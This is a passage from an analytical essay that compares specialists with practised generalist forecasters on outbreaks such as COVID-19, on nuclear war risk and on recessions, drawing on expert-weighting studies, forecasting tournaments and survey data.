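The analyst then gives each specialist two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would match the true answers at least as badly by chance. With ten seed questions, such a person would have three or more answers outside the 90% ranges about 7% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000. The full score also checks the middle values. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so specialists cannot do well by giving huge ones. A specialist's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Calibration scores differ between specialists by factors of thousands,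 so narrow ranges rarely make up for being wrong often. The analyst uses the weights to average the specialists' answers to the target questions.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, gathered 33 real uses of the model. In one, 11 specialists assessed whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie and answered 15 seed questions. Weighting the specialists equally gave the panel a calibration score of 0.31 and an information score of 0.29. Weighting them by performance raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.86.

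That comparison favors weighting, because the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them. So Colson and Cooke recalculated the weights from 80% of each panel's seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. The carp panel still scored about twice as well with weighting as with equal weights. Weighting had also improved the San Diego panel's score on the full set, but on held-out questions that panel scored less than half as well as with equal weights. Weighting scored higher in 26 of the 33 panels, which would happen about once in a thousand times if weighting made no difference.

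The gain from weighting came from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the weighted panels were about twice as informative as the equal-weight panels, but their calibration scores were only about three quarters as high. A minister planning for the worst case may therefore prefer equal weights.

Other researchers have been less convinced by weighting. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time from 14 studies and found that weighting did better in nine, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke replied that removing one question at a time biases the test against weighting. For example, if one specialist gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five of each, they deserve equal weight and together give tails a 50% chance. If one tails is removed, the specialist who favoured heads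 gets four times the weight of the other, and together they give the missing tails only a 32% chance. Cooke's arithmetic is right, and the 80% test is fairer.

A more serious objection is that all these tests use seed questions to predict other seed questions. The answers to target questions rarely become known, which is why people ask specialists about them. Hanea and Nane call the link from seed questions to target questions one of the model's main assumptions, and say researchers do not yet know how well specialists extrapolate to neighbouring subjects. They cite two studies in which specialists who gave good ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

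The assumption that experts who do well on seed questions (test questions with known answers) will also forecast well is weakest for new risks, because the seed questions have to be about something else. When analysts needed estimates for a parasite in an oyster species in which it had not been studied, they used closely related seed questions, about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. A nuclear specialist who gives good ranges for the size of foreign arsenals has shown care with numbers and knowledge of the field, but estimating the chance that someone will use those weapons is a different task.

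## Who forecast COVID-19 and other outbreaks better?

Outbreaks happen often enough for researchers to score forecasts about them, and both specialists and generalists made numerical forecasts during COVID-19. In the most famous earlier outbreak scare in the United States, officials acted without asking for one.

### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a soldier at the army base at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of influenza, and laboratories found a swine virus that seemed related to the cause of the 1918 pandemic. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), by the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, reconstructs what followed. The head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the next winter. Within days the health secretary wrote to the budget director that there was evidence a major epidemic would come and that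 it was projected to kill a million Americans. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated before the government halted the programme in December because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the scientific advisers afterwards and found that their private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to about 20%. Ford therefore never learned that his advisers thought a pandemic unlikely, or that their estimates differed tenfold. Vaccination could still have been reasonable at low odds, since a 2% chance of a million deaths is 20,000 deaths on average, but low odds would have strengthened the case for making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. One adviser, Russell Alexander, leaned that way and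 asked what new evidence would make the others change the plan. He got no real answer, and the advisers had no stated probability to revise as the summer passed with no further outbreaks.

No forecasters had scored records in 1976, so the case supports asking specialists for probabilities but doesn't show whether generalists would have given better ones.

### Early warning of COVID-19

Neither group has been shown to be better at raising the alarm. On 30 December 2019, ProMED, a newsletter run by infectious disease specialists, relayed reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. The Institute for Progress essay credits an anonymous user of the forecasting site Metaculus with one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19, when many public health experts were playing down the danger. But a site with thousands of users will usually have someone who was early, and an official in January 2020 could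 not have known which user to believe.

Groups of superforecasters and disease-modelling specialists both underestimated how fast reported COVID-19 cases would grow in early 2020. On 20 February, superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, as the blogger Scott Alexander recalled in *A Failure, but Not of Prediction* (2020). The World Health Organization's count on 20 March was about 234,000. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes a panel of specialists that began forecasting American case counts on 18 February. In its first four weekly surveys, the panel's median forecast for the coming weekend was on average 51% below the number that states then reported. Reported counts were hard to forecast because testing was growing along with the virus, but both groups also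 had trouble forecasting a number that kept multiplying.

These were different questions over different periods, so they can't show which group was worse.

### Cases and deaths, weeks to months ahead

Practised generalists probably forecast case counts a week or two ahead slightly better than specialists did. The evidence on deaths is mixed, and leans toward specialists on the longest forecasts.

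McAndrew and Reich's panel had 41 members, all of whom had spent much of their careers building or interpreting models of infectious disease. About 19 answered each week for 13 weeks. The researchers averaged the members' probability distributions with equal weights. This average was more accurate than most individual members on 36 of 44 scored questions. Weighting members by past performance, which helped most of the panels in Cooke's collection, made no significant difference because the most accurate members changed from week to week.

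The panel did well on the most important question, the death toll. In mid-March, with fewer than 100 Americans dead, it put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year at 66%, and of more than 250,000 at nearly 50%. A model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000. The count at the end of December was 336,802, which was within the panel's range in every survey. But the ranges were very wide, with an upper end of 1.7 million in the 30 March survey.

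From the tenth survey on, Metaculus users also answered the panel's questions, which is the closest thing to a direct contest between specialists and practised generalists in the pandemic. Metaculus itself published the comparison. On four questions where forecasters spread probabilities over several possible answers, the modellers' average Brier score was 0.66 and Metaculus's was 0.30 (scores run from 0 to 2, and lower is better). These averages exclude a question on which Metaculus users did badly, and whose wording confused them about which day's count would settle it. Including it narrows the gap to 0.73 against 0.51.

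Four other questions asked for a number:

| Quantity, early May 2020 | Outcome | Modellers' median | Metaculus median |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deaths | 72,527 | 69,945 | 63,700 |
| Illinois deaths | 3,349 | 2,784 | 2,570 |
| Louisiana deaths | 2,267 | 2,814 | 2,200 |
| Georgia, new cases per day | 659 | 1,044 | 702 |

The average error was 25.8% for the modellers and 11.2% for Metaculus, but nearly all of that difference comes from Georgia. McAndrew and Reich report the same 1,044 as the panel's forecast if the state kept loosening its restrictions, and 487 if it did not. They judge that the second case was closer to what happened. On the three death counts alone, the average error was 14.9% for the modellers and 12.8% for Metaculus, though the modellers were closer on two of the three.

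The panel was also closer on the longest forecast. In early May its median for American deaths by the end of the year was 256,000 and Metaculus's was 197,000, both too low. A policymaker who knew only the Brier scores would have deferred to the less accurate group here, although this is a single question and both groups' ranges included the outcome.

### Specialists and the public

A much larger survey compared specialists with people who had no forecasting record. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, questioned 140 British specialists and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The specialists were mostly statisticians, disease modellers and clinicians, recruited through social media. Everyone forecast four quantities for the end of the year and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75%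 chance of containing the answer.

| Quantity | Outcome | Specialists' median | Public's median | Specialists' ranges that held the outcome | Public's ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

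The specialists were better on every line, and they also beat the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. But on most questions, the specialists' ranges missed the true value about twice as often as they should have. The last three outcomes are model estimates, and the four questions are closely linked, since one larger-than-expected wave would make several answers wrong at once.

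Specialists can also overestimate outbreaks. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which four of seven "best case" predictions were higher than the actual death toll. Widening specialists' ranges is therefore safer than always adjusting their forecasts in one direction. This may be most needed for the specialists officials hear from most, because Tetlock found that experts who more often advised policymakers or spoke to the media were more overconfident.

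None of this is evidence against calibrated generalists. Recchia and colleagues say they would not expect specialists untrained in forecasting to beat large groups of practised forecasters.

### People who were both

The project that best separates subject knowledge from forecasting practice is a tournament that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran with Hypermind, a forecasting company, from January 2019 to March 2020 (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021, *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*). Its 562 volunteers made forecasts about 19 diseases, including Ebola, influenza and, in the final months, COVID-19. The tournament had 61 questions with 217 possible answers in total, which the Institute for Progress essay counts as 217 problems.

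Just over half the volunteers were public health professionals, and 15% worked in other health fields. Hypermind also invited people who had done well in its markets on politics and business. Of the 132 invitees who took part, only 11 had any health background.

People with a health background made up 69% of the volunteers and seven of the ten top finishers, about as expected if the background made no difference. Hypermind's own forecasters made up 23% of the volunteers but five of the top ten. The winner was one of only five participants who were both public health professionals and vetted forecasters. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that forecasting practice helped more than a health career, and that having both helped most.

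The unpublished study in which forecasters had a 3% lead over experts was an extension of this project, according to Leech and Yagudin's review. A gap that small could come from one group revising its forecasts more often, which such studies often fail to control for. The gap might also be larger for specialists who would never enter a forecasting contest.

How the organisers combined the forecasts made far more difference than whether the forecasters were specialists or generalists. The average volunteer scored 0.466 (lower is better), no better than giving every answer the same probability. A plain average of all the forecasts scored 0.331. An algorithm similar to the Good Judgment Project's best method scored 0.245, better than any individual. A health ministry that replaced its specialists with generalists for a 3% gain would miss most of the available improvement if it still consulted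 forecasters one at a time.

### People against models

Other studies compared human forecasters with computer models, the source of much specialist advice on outbreaks. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected weekly forecasts from October 2020 to March 2021 and scored them with a measure that penalises both missing the outcome and giving needlessly wide ranges. Two weeks ahead, the combined human forecast had 11% less error than a combination of the other research groups' models for cases, but 26% more for deaths. Deaths follow cases after a delay that a model can calculate, while the number of new cases depends on behaviour and policy, which a person may foresee more easily.

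The human forecasts were badly overconfident. Their 90% ranges for cases contained the outcome 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The study had only 32 participants, 17 of whom called themselves experts, and each number typically had about six forecasters. Most participants dropped out after one attempt, and the only two who forecast every week were among the study's researchers.

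A follow-up study, *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024), compared 21 self-described experts with the rest of its 90 participants. For cases two weeks ahead, the experts' combined forecast had 6% more error than the whole crowd's, and the non-experts' had 7% more. For deaths, which group did better depended on whether the researchers scored absolute or proportional errors. The experts' 90% ranges for cases included the outcome 77% of the time, against 54% for the non-experts. The non-experts had no proven forecasting records, and the study covered only 13 weeks of one summer. But the whole crowd beat both groups on nearly every measure, including when the two groups were almost equally good.

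In Britain, forecasts that people entered directly beat the combined models on deaths and narrowly lost to them on cases when scored in absolute numbers, so the earlier pattern on deaths did not clearly repeat. The finding that people forecast cases better and models forecast deaths better may therefore be specific to one winter in two countries.

*A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) is older but more relevant to new risks, because it covers a disease that was unfamiliar to most forecasters in the region. People beat models on two American flu seasons but did slightly worse than the models when chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, reached the Americas.

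### The effect of measures

A minister deciding whether to close schools would benefit most from a forecast of how many cases there would be with and without the closure. Hardly anyone has tested generalists on forecasts like these, so there is no evidence that they do better than specialists.

McAndrew and Reich asked their modellers to forecast new COVID-19 cases in three reopening states, with and without looser restrictions. The panel expected loosening to raise new cases from 487 to 1,044 a day in Georgia, and by about two thirds in Texas and in Washington state. In each state, the forecast for the scenario the researchers judged closer to what happened was also closer to the real count, with errors of 18% in Georgia, 23% in Texas and 5% in Washington.

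Those errors look respectable, but they do not show that the modellers were right about the effect of loosening restrictions, because only one of the two scenarios happened in each state. Nobody knows what Texas would have looked like had it stayed closed. Deciding which scenario came true also took some judgment. Georgia let many businesses reopen in late April, but McAndrew and Reich matched it to the scenario without loosening because the state extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. If Georgia is matched to the scenario with loosening instead, the panel's error there was 75%.

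Randomised experiments avoid this problem by observing both groups. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis collected forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials, including one on COVID-19 vaccination. When asked which of two policies would work better, 65% of individual academics chose correctly, compared with 50% from guessing. Nobody asked forecasters with proven records the same questions.

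An ordinary forecast can also mislead a minister who treats it as a prediction of what will happen without action. A forecaster who expects a lockdown will predict fewer deaths, and an official may wrongly take the low number as a reason to skip the lockdown. In Germany in November 2020, the human forecasters adjusted to falling cases faster than the models did, possibly because they knew that the government had just announced restrictions. Bosse and colleagues warn that people may find it hard to keep the policies they expect out of their forecasts. A policymaker therefore has to specify in the question which policy to assume, whichever group is answering, and will usually need specialists to explain why a measure would work.

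### Mpox, bird flu and later comparisons

When mpox spread outside Africa in 2022, McAndrew and another group of colleagues collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 people between May and July. Individuals tended to underestimate the outbreak, as they had with COVID-19. Their combined forecast was more accurate than three simple statistical models from two to eight weeks ahead, but less accurate than a forecast of no change at one week. The published results don't compare the specialists among the forecasters with the generalists.

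There appears to be no scored comparison of generalists and specialists on H5N1 bird flu, which spread through American dairy herds in 2024. The CDC has specialists rate such viruses from 1 to 10 on ten features, and it rated the American strains of 2024 a "moderate" pandemic risk. The agency says the rating is not a prediction, so an official who wants a probability of a pandemic has to look elsewhere, such as on forecasting sites, which now publish one.

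In the most recent study, *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), 114 American public health officials at a workshop forecast the 2024/25 flu season in Pennsylvania. They did better than computer models at predicting which of two flu strains would dominate, and gave less probability to implausible outcomes. The study included no generalists. Seasonal flu also has decades of past cases, so the result may not carry over to a new virus, let alone to an outbreak engineered with the help of an AI model.

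Specialists can practise forecasting on the job. Davies and Ferris (2022, *Human judgement forecasting tournaments*) ran two small COVID-19 contests among doctors and others training in public health in the English East Midlands. Most participants beat the benchmark, but participation fell from 17 in the first contest to nine in the second. A health department could run such contests during ordinary flu seasons to learn which of its staff forecast well.

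## What can either group know about the chance of nuclear war?

Forecasters can't learn from a series of past nuclear wars the way they can from past outbreaks. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so forecasters have to estimate any base rate from decades without nuclear war.

### Base rates from 81 years without use

A standard way to estimate the yearly chance of nuclear war is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the rule puts its chance in the next year at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Nuclear weapons were not used in war in the 81 years from 1946 to 2026, so the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2%. It assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly chance from 0% to 100% was equally likely. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to chances near 0% and 100%. This changes the formula to (*s* + ½)/(*n* + 1) and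 the estimate to 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. We can't tell from 81 years without wartime use which starting assumption is better.

The two formulas give about a 19% and a 10% chance of at least one wartime use of nuclear weapons between 2027 and 2045. Both treat every year alike, so 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as 1992.

The estimate also depends on which past events the forecaster counts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which specialists and superforecasters forecast and debated the same dangers. When asked about nuclear weapons killing more than a tenth of humanity, most participants who gave a base rate said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people. Others counted the two bombings as one or two hostile uses in 77 years. Some excluded them because they happened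 during a world war. One team wrote that the choice could change the estimate by an order of magnitude or more.

| What the forecaster counts | Record | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime nuclear use since 1946 | 0 in 81 years | 1.2% (Laplace) or 0.6% (Jeffreys) |
| Wartime nuclear use, including 1945 | 1 year in 82 | 2.4% (Laplace) |
| Outbreaks of world war since 1900 | 2 in 127 years | 1.6%, before asking whether the war turns nuclear |
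| Serious false alarms | 2 in 50 years | 4%, before asking whether the alarm leads to war |

Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022), a set of forecasts by 13 of the site's most accurate users, counts as false alarms a Soviet warning failure in 1983 and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar picked up in 1995. If one such alarm in ten led to nuclear war, the yearly chance of war would be 0.4%, and if one in a hundred did, it would be 0.04%. The historical record doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth, and some near misses may still be secret. The number of world wars is also a weak guide, because fear of nuclear weapons may be why there has been none since 1945.

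None of these classes directly gives the chance of a war that kills ten million people. Laplace's rule assigns the same 1.2% to a single wartime warhead and to a war on that scale, since neither has happened since 1945, yet the larger event must be less likely. A forecaster therefore has to judge how often a first use would grow that large. Set against Laplace's 19%, the nuclear specialists' 5% implies that about one wartime use in four would do so, and the superforecasters' 1% implies about one in nineteen. (Both groups answered in 2024, so the periods match only roughly.)

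The XPT results fit this reading. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030, and the median nuclear specialist gave 4.5%, though only four specialists answered. The Jeffreys prior would have given about 5% for any wartime use. For the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, the medians were 4% for superforecasters and 8% for specialists. For human extinction, they were 0.074% and 0.55%. The groups were close on the question nearest to the historical record. They were further apart on outcomes that depended on how far a war would spread and whether its smoke would chill the climate (nuclear winter).

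### What lay behind the 5% and the 1%

In the 2024 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, participants explained their forecasts in writing. Those with high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Those with low estimates pointed to deterrence, better safety mechanisms and the fact that no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Some added that killing ten million people would require an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities.

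The superforecasters were aware of the specialists' views. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to predict the specialists' median forecast of catastrophe, and the superforecasters did so more accurately than the specialists. The two groups also gave similar answers on whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation, with no statistically significant difference. The specialists were better at predicting one another's forecasts of nearer events, such as a test or a border conflict.

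The two groups differ on what might start a war, but much of their disagreement seems to be about what would happen after one starts. The median specialist saw a 5% chance of a conflict between Russia and the United States killing more than 500 people in a year by 2030, and the median superforecaster saw 1.8%. Both said that such a conflict would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe, which would raise the specialists' estimate to about 15% and the superforecasters' to about 3%, still a fivefold gap. A deliberate nuclear attack by 2030 would multiply the specialists' estimate by four and the superforecasters' by 6.7, giving about 20% and 7%. These products are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

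The groups agreed far more about which policies would help. Each participant estimated how much a policy would reduce the risk of catastrophe:

| Policy | Specialists' median cut in risk | Superforecasters' median cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by each nuclear-armed state to prevent accidental or mistaken use | 20% | 10% |
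| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% |
| Full ratification of the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| Ending the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% |
| Treaty against producing new bomb material | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Both groups ranked the communications network and the reviews highest when choosing where they would spend $500 million, so an official choosing among these six policies would get much the same advice from either group. The advice would differ for an official comparing nuclear risk with other dangers, because the median specialist thought the network would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points and the median superforecaster thought it would reduce it by 0.1.

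The agreement holds only for the policies on the list, which Williams and colleagues say leaned toward reducing arsenals. The survey offered few options to specialists who believe that stronger arsenals make war less likely. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (Harvard Kennedy School, 2025), which describes a later presentation of the study, reports that participants also put relatively little weight on two much-debated ideas, a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first and an end to the president's sole authority to launch them.

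### A specialist checks the forecasters' work

An exchange in March 2022 shows the same disagreement step by step. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022), a group that had won two seasons of the CSET-Foretell forecasting competition, published an estimate of the nuclear risk of staying in London for the next month. Five of its members and three other forecasters gave answers that differed by as much as a factor of four million. After dropping the highest and lowest answers, the group estimated 24 deaths per million people.

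Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked on the New START arms treaty for the US Senate, answered the same questions and estimated a risk 15 times higher.

| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| London is hit, given an exchange | 18% | 65% |
| A well-informed resident fails to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
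| A resident still there dies | 78% | 78% |
| Overall risk of death within the month | 0.0024% | 0.037% |

Much of the disagreement between the forecasters and Scoblic about the chance of leaving in time came from a misunderstanding. The forecasters were thinking of readers who would leave at early warning signs, while Scoblic was picturing people trying to flee after nuclear fighting had begun. He later agreed that people who left early would have a better chance.

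Each side corrected the other on the chance of a nuclear exchange. The forecasters had partly justified their low figure by citing new ways to calm a crisis since the Cold War, with a link to a page on the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Scoblic pointed out that the hotline dates from 1963 and that most US-Russian arms control agreements had since collapsed. The forecasters replied that the published estimate Scoblic had adjusted upward to get a peacetime baseline, 0.38% a year, was an arithmetic mean of earlier estimates, which a few high answers can dominate. Averaging the odds geometrically gave 0.13%. Scoblic accepted the correction. The 0.10% in the table, however, came from a different calculation, which multiplied a 5% chance of conventional war between NATO and Russia within a year by a 25% chance that it would turn nuclear, then divided by twelve to get a monthly figure.

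The estimates differed most on whether London would be hit. Scoblic knew that Russian doctrine lists political centres among its targets and that a head of US Strategic Command had described an annual exercise as always ending in global nuclear war. But Scoblic also wrote that strategists had argued since the start of the Cold War about whether a nuclear war could stay limited, with little data to go on. The forecasters objected to treating such ignorance as a reason to start near 50%. With four possible outcomes, from a one-off accident to a strike on London, a person who knew nothing would give each 25%. Scoblic answered that anyone could make the figure for a large war as low as they liked by listing more kinds of small war. This is the reference class problem again, which neither subject knowledge nor forecasting skill solves.

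In the exchange, the specialist corrected the forecasters on treaties, weapons and doctrine, and the forecasters corrected the specialist on averaging, but neither had evidence on the step that mattered most. Some specialists refuse to give a number at all. Scoblic quotes James Acton, who had studied nuclear weapons for more than 15 years, as saying he could not estimate even the order of magnitude of the chance of nuclear use. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, calls both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain.

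### October 2022

The forecasters' confidence in their own methods fell that autumn as Ukraine retook territory. In March, the 13 Metaculus forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a nuclear detonation in Ukraine by the end of the year had been 1% or less. In October, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon there at 5.3% within a month and 16% within a year. The seven members' one-year estimates ranged from 0.5% to 42%. One member wrote that the proven technique of working from base rates was less applicable here. The group's write-up also mentions a former senior US official who had put the chance at 20% by the end of the year. Its author had thought this too high at the time and now regretted not deferring more to the official.

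Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, but that favours a forecast of 5% over one of 20% by a factor of only 1.2.

Some estimates from that autumn can never be scored. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the journalist Bob Woodward reported that US intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew without being encircled, so the condition was never met. The intelligence also apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. If the warnings worked, the estimate looks exaggerated partly because it helped prevent nuclear use.

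### Thirty-six people on escalation

The Carnegie Endowment ran a pilot study in 2024 to find out whether forecasting could help governments manage a nuclear crisis. Its three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, brought together 36 nuclear specialists, country specialists, skilled forecasters and other academics. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would climb from each of these stages to the next:

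1. A hundred more people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary strikes a US state.

For one of the China crises, the highest and lowest estimates of reaching the last stage differed by a factor of about a hundred billion billion. Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of five steps. A 10% chance at each step gives one in 100,000 overall, while a 1% chance gives one in ten billion. Participants also disagreed about how an all-out war would come about. Each tended to put 70% to 75% of its probability on a single path, but for every crisis the group named at least five different paths as the most likely.

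The researchers attribute the spread mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate rather than to forecasting as a method. The method may explain more of the spread than they suggest, because they report that some participants still struggled with conditional probabilities after practising them, and these errors also multiply along the chain.

Specialists were more pessimistic than forecasters in the 2024 survey, but not in the pilot. The pilot is weak evidence against a difference between the groups, because it had so few people and their estimates varied so widely that a fivefold difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Nuclear specialists did expect a conflict to move quickly, while forecasters mostly expected it to take longer and said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

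There was more agreement on whether a nuclear war would stay small. In about two thirds of the answers, a war was rated most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use and least likely to reach a US state. This seems more hopeful than Scoblic's 65% for London, but the pilot's definition of "use" included a test or demonstration blast outside the adversary's territory, which is easier to contain than an attack on NATO.

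Participants also thought nuclear alerts could come early. Their estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that fewer than a hundred more people would have died by the time the adversary put its forces on alert. The researchers suggest that governments focus more on preventing early alerts, which are better understood than nuclear use because they have happened before. When asked how to reduce the risk, participants at all three workshops recommended hotlines and other ways to communicate in a crisis, similar to the policy both groups favoured most in the 2024 survey. But the researchers suspect most participants would have recommended the same things without the exercise.

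The Carnegie Endowment researchers advise forecasters to give probabilities of nuclear use to one significant figure, or only to the nearest power of ten, and to state how uncertain they are. Leaders should treat such estimates as one input among many and ask to see the individual answers behind a consensus figure. The researchers do not expect forecasting to show reliably how a particular action would change the risk.

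They also recommend asking each adviser which path to nuclear war seems most likely. The answer matters because different paths call for different precautions. Metaculus's forecasters and Samotsvety both gave low probabilities in March 2022, but they described different dangers. Metaculus's forecasters thought a full-scale war would most likely begin with an accident or false alarm, which calls for better warning systems. Samotsvety thought an attack on London was less likely than a scenario in which NATO troops intervened in Ukraine and Russia struck a military target, which calls for restraint in sending troops.

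## Who foresaw financial crises?

Recessions and banking crises, unlike nuclear wars, happen often enough for researchers to score the specialists who forecast them. But nobody scored a panel of calibrated generalists against economists before the financial crisis of 2008, so the record can show how specialists fail but not whether generalists would have done better.

### Recessions a year ahead

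An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They used the International Monetary Fund's (IMF's) forecasts and the average forecast of private economists published monthly by Consensus Economics. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession, which gave 153 recessions, or about one year in eight.

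| Date of the private forecast | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153 other years) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The IMF forecast 6 of the 153 in April of the year before, so a government that asked both sources would have learned little more than by asking one.

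These counts make the economists look somewhat worse than they were. A growth forecast usually falls below zero only when the forecaster thinks a recession more likely than not, so an economist who gave each recession a 30% chance would have forecast none of the 153. But the size of the errors shows that the economists foresaw little. In April of the year before a recession, they expected growth of about 3% on average, close to their forecasts for ordinary years. They started lowering their forecasts around the middle of that year, but by too little.

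### The probabilities economists gave in 2007 and 2008

The official dating committee in the United States later decided that a recession had begun in December 2007. In June of that year, economists on the Wall Street Journal's panel put the chance of a recession at 23%, according to the blog post *Economists* (2008). In September, as credit markets seized up, another panel of about 50 economists raised its estimate from one in four to one in three (International Business Times' *Chances of recession rise in Blue Chip forecast*). The Journal panel's estimate rose to 38% in December, 40% in January 2008 and 49% in early February.

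The economists saw a recession approaching but did not foresee how bad it would be. On 30 November 2007, the Chicago Fed's *U.S. Economic Growth Will Be Somewhat Below Potential in 2008* (2007) gave a median forecast of 2.5% growth for the coming year. According to a passage from Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, reproduced in Investment Performance Guy's *The art of predicting* (2013), economists in the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters saw a 1 in 500 chance of a crash as bad as the one that came.

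In February 2008, the 50 economists in the Philadelphia Fed's survey gave a 47% chance that output would shrink that quarter, but their central forecast was growth of 0.7% (The Bond Buyer's *Philly Fed Forecasters See Much Weaker Growth*). The bank summarized the forecasters as "not predicting a contraction". An official who read only the summary would have missed that they thought the odds were nearly even. *Philadelphia Fed Survey Predicts No Recession* reported that nearly two thirds of Americans told pollsters that same month that the economy was already shrinking. That doesn't make the public better forecasters, because people who are usually gloomy about the economy will be right whenever a recession arrives.

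Scavette (2014), in *Are We in a Recession?*, checked the survey's current-quarter probabilities from 1968 to 2014. The country was not in recession in any of the 131 quarters when the average was 20% or less. It was in recession in 9 of the 15 quarters when the average was between 30% and 50%, including the first quarter of 2008. A reading of 47% was therefore a stronger warning than it seemed. The comparison is imperfect because the survey asks whether output will fall in a single quarter, and a recession is a longer decline. Even so, officials can use a scored record like this one to correct a group's probabilities.

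### Newer scores, and a recession that never came

Later research has found the same economists overconfident, particularly about the more distant future. A study of 16,559 forecasts from the survey since 1968 found that they were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time (The Irish Times (2024)). When they claimed to be certain, they were right two thirds of the time. Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed and colleagues found that the economists' stated uncertainty roughly matched their actual errors for forecasts up to a year ahead, but not beyond (Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog).

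These economists get feedback every quarter, so their overconfidence supports Kahneman and Klein's view that feedback is not enough when the environment is irregular.

In late 2022, many economists predicted a recession that did not come, the opposite of their mistake in 2008. The Federal Reserve was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and they expected this to cause a recession, as it had in the 1970s. The Survey of Professional Forecasters put the chance that output would fall in the next quarter at 47.2%, the highest since 2009 (Yardeni QuickTakes). Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 100% (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023). Economists' average estimate of the chance of a recession stayed at about 65% for most of 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

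The survey's 47.2% forecast is defensible, because an event with that probability fails to happen about half the time. The 65% forecast was a moderate miss. The 100% forecast received the worst possible Brier score, and a forecast that certain gives a minister no reason to plan for any other outcome.

### Generalists on interest rates

Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that the company's superforecasters were 30% ahead of futures prices on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions in 2024 and 2025, citing an analysis in the Financial Times. In December 2025 the company expected to beat the futures market for the third year in a row, and to be about twice as accurate as the market in 2025 (Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025)).

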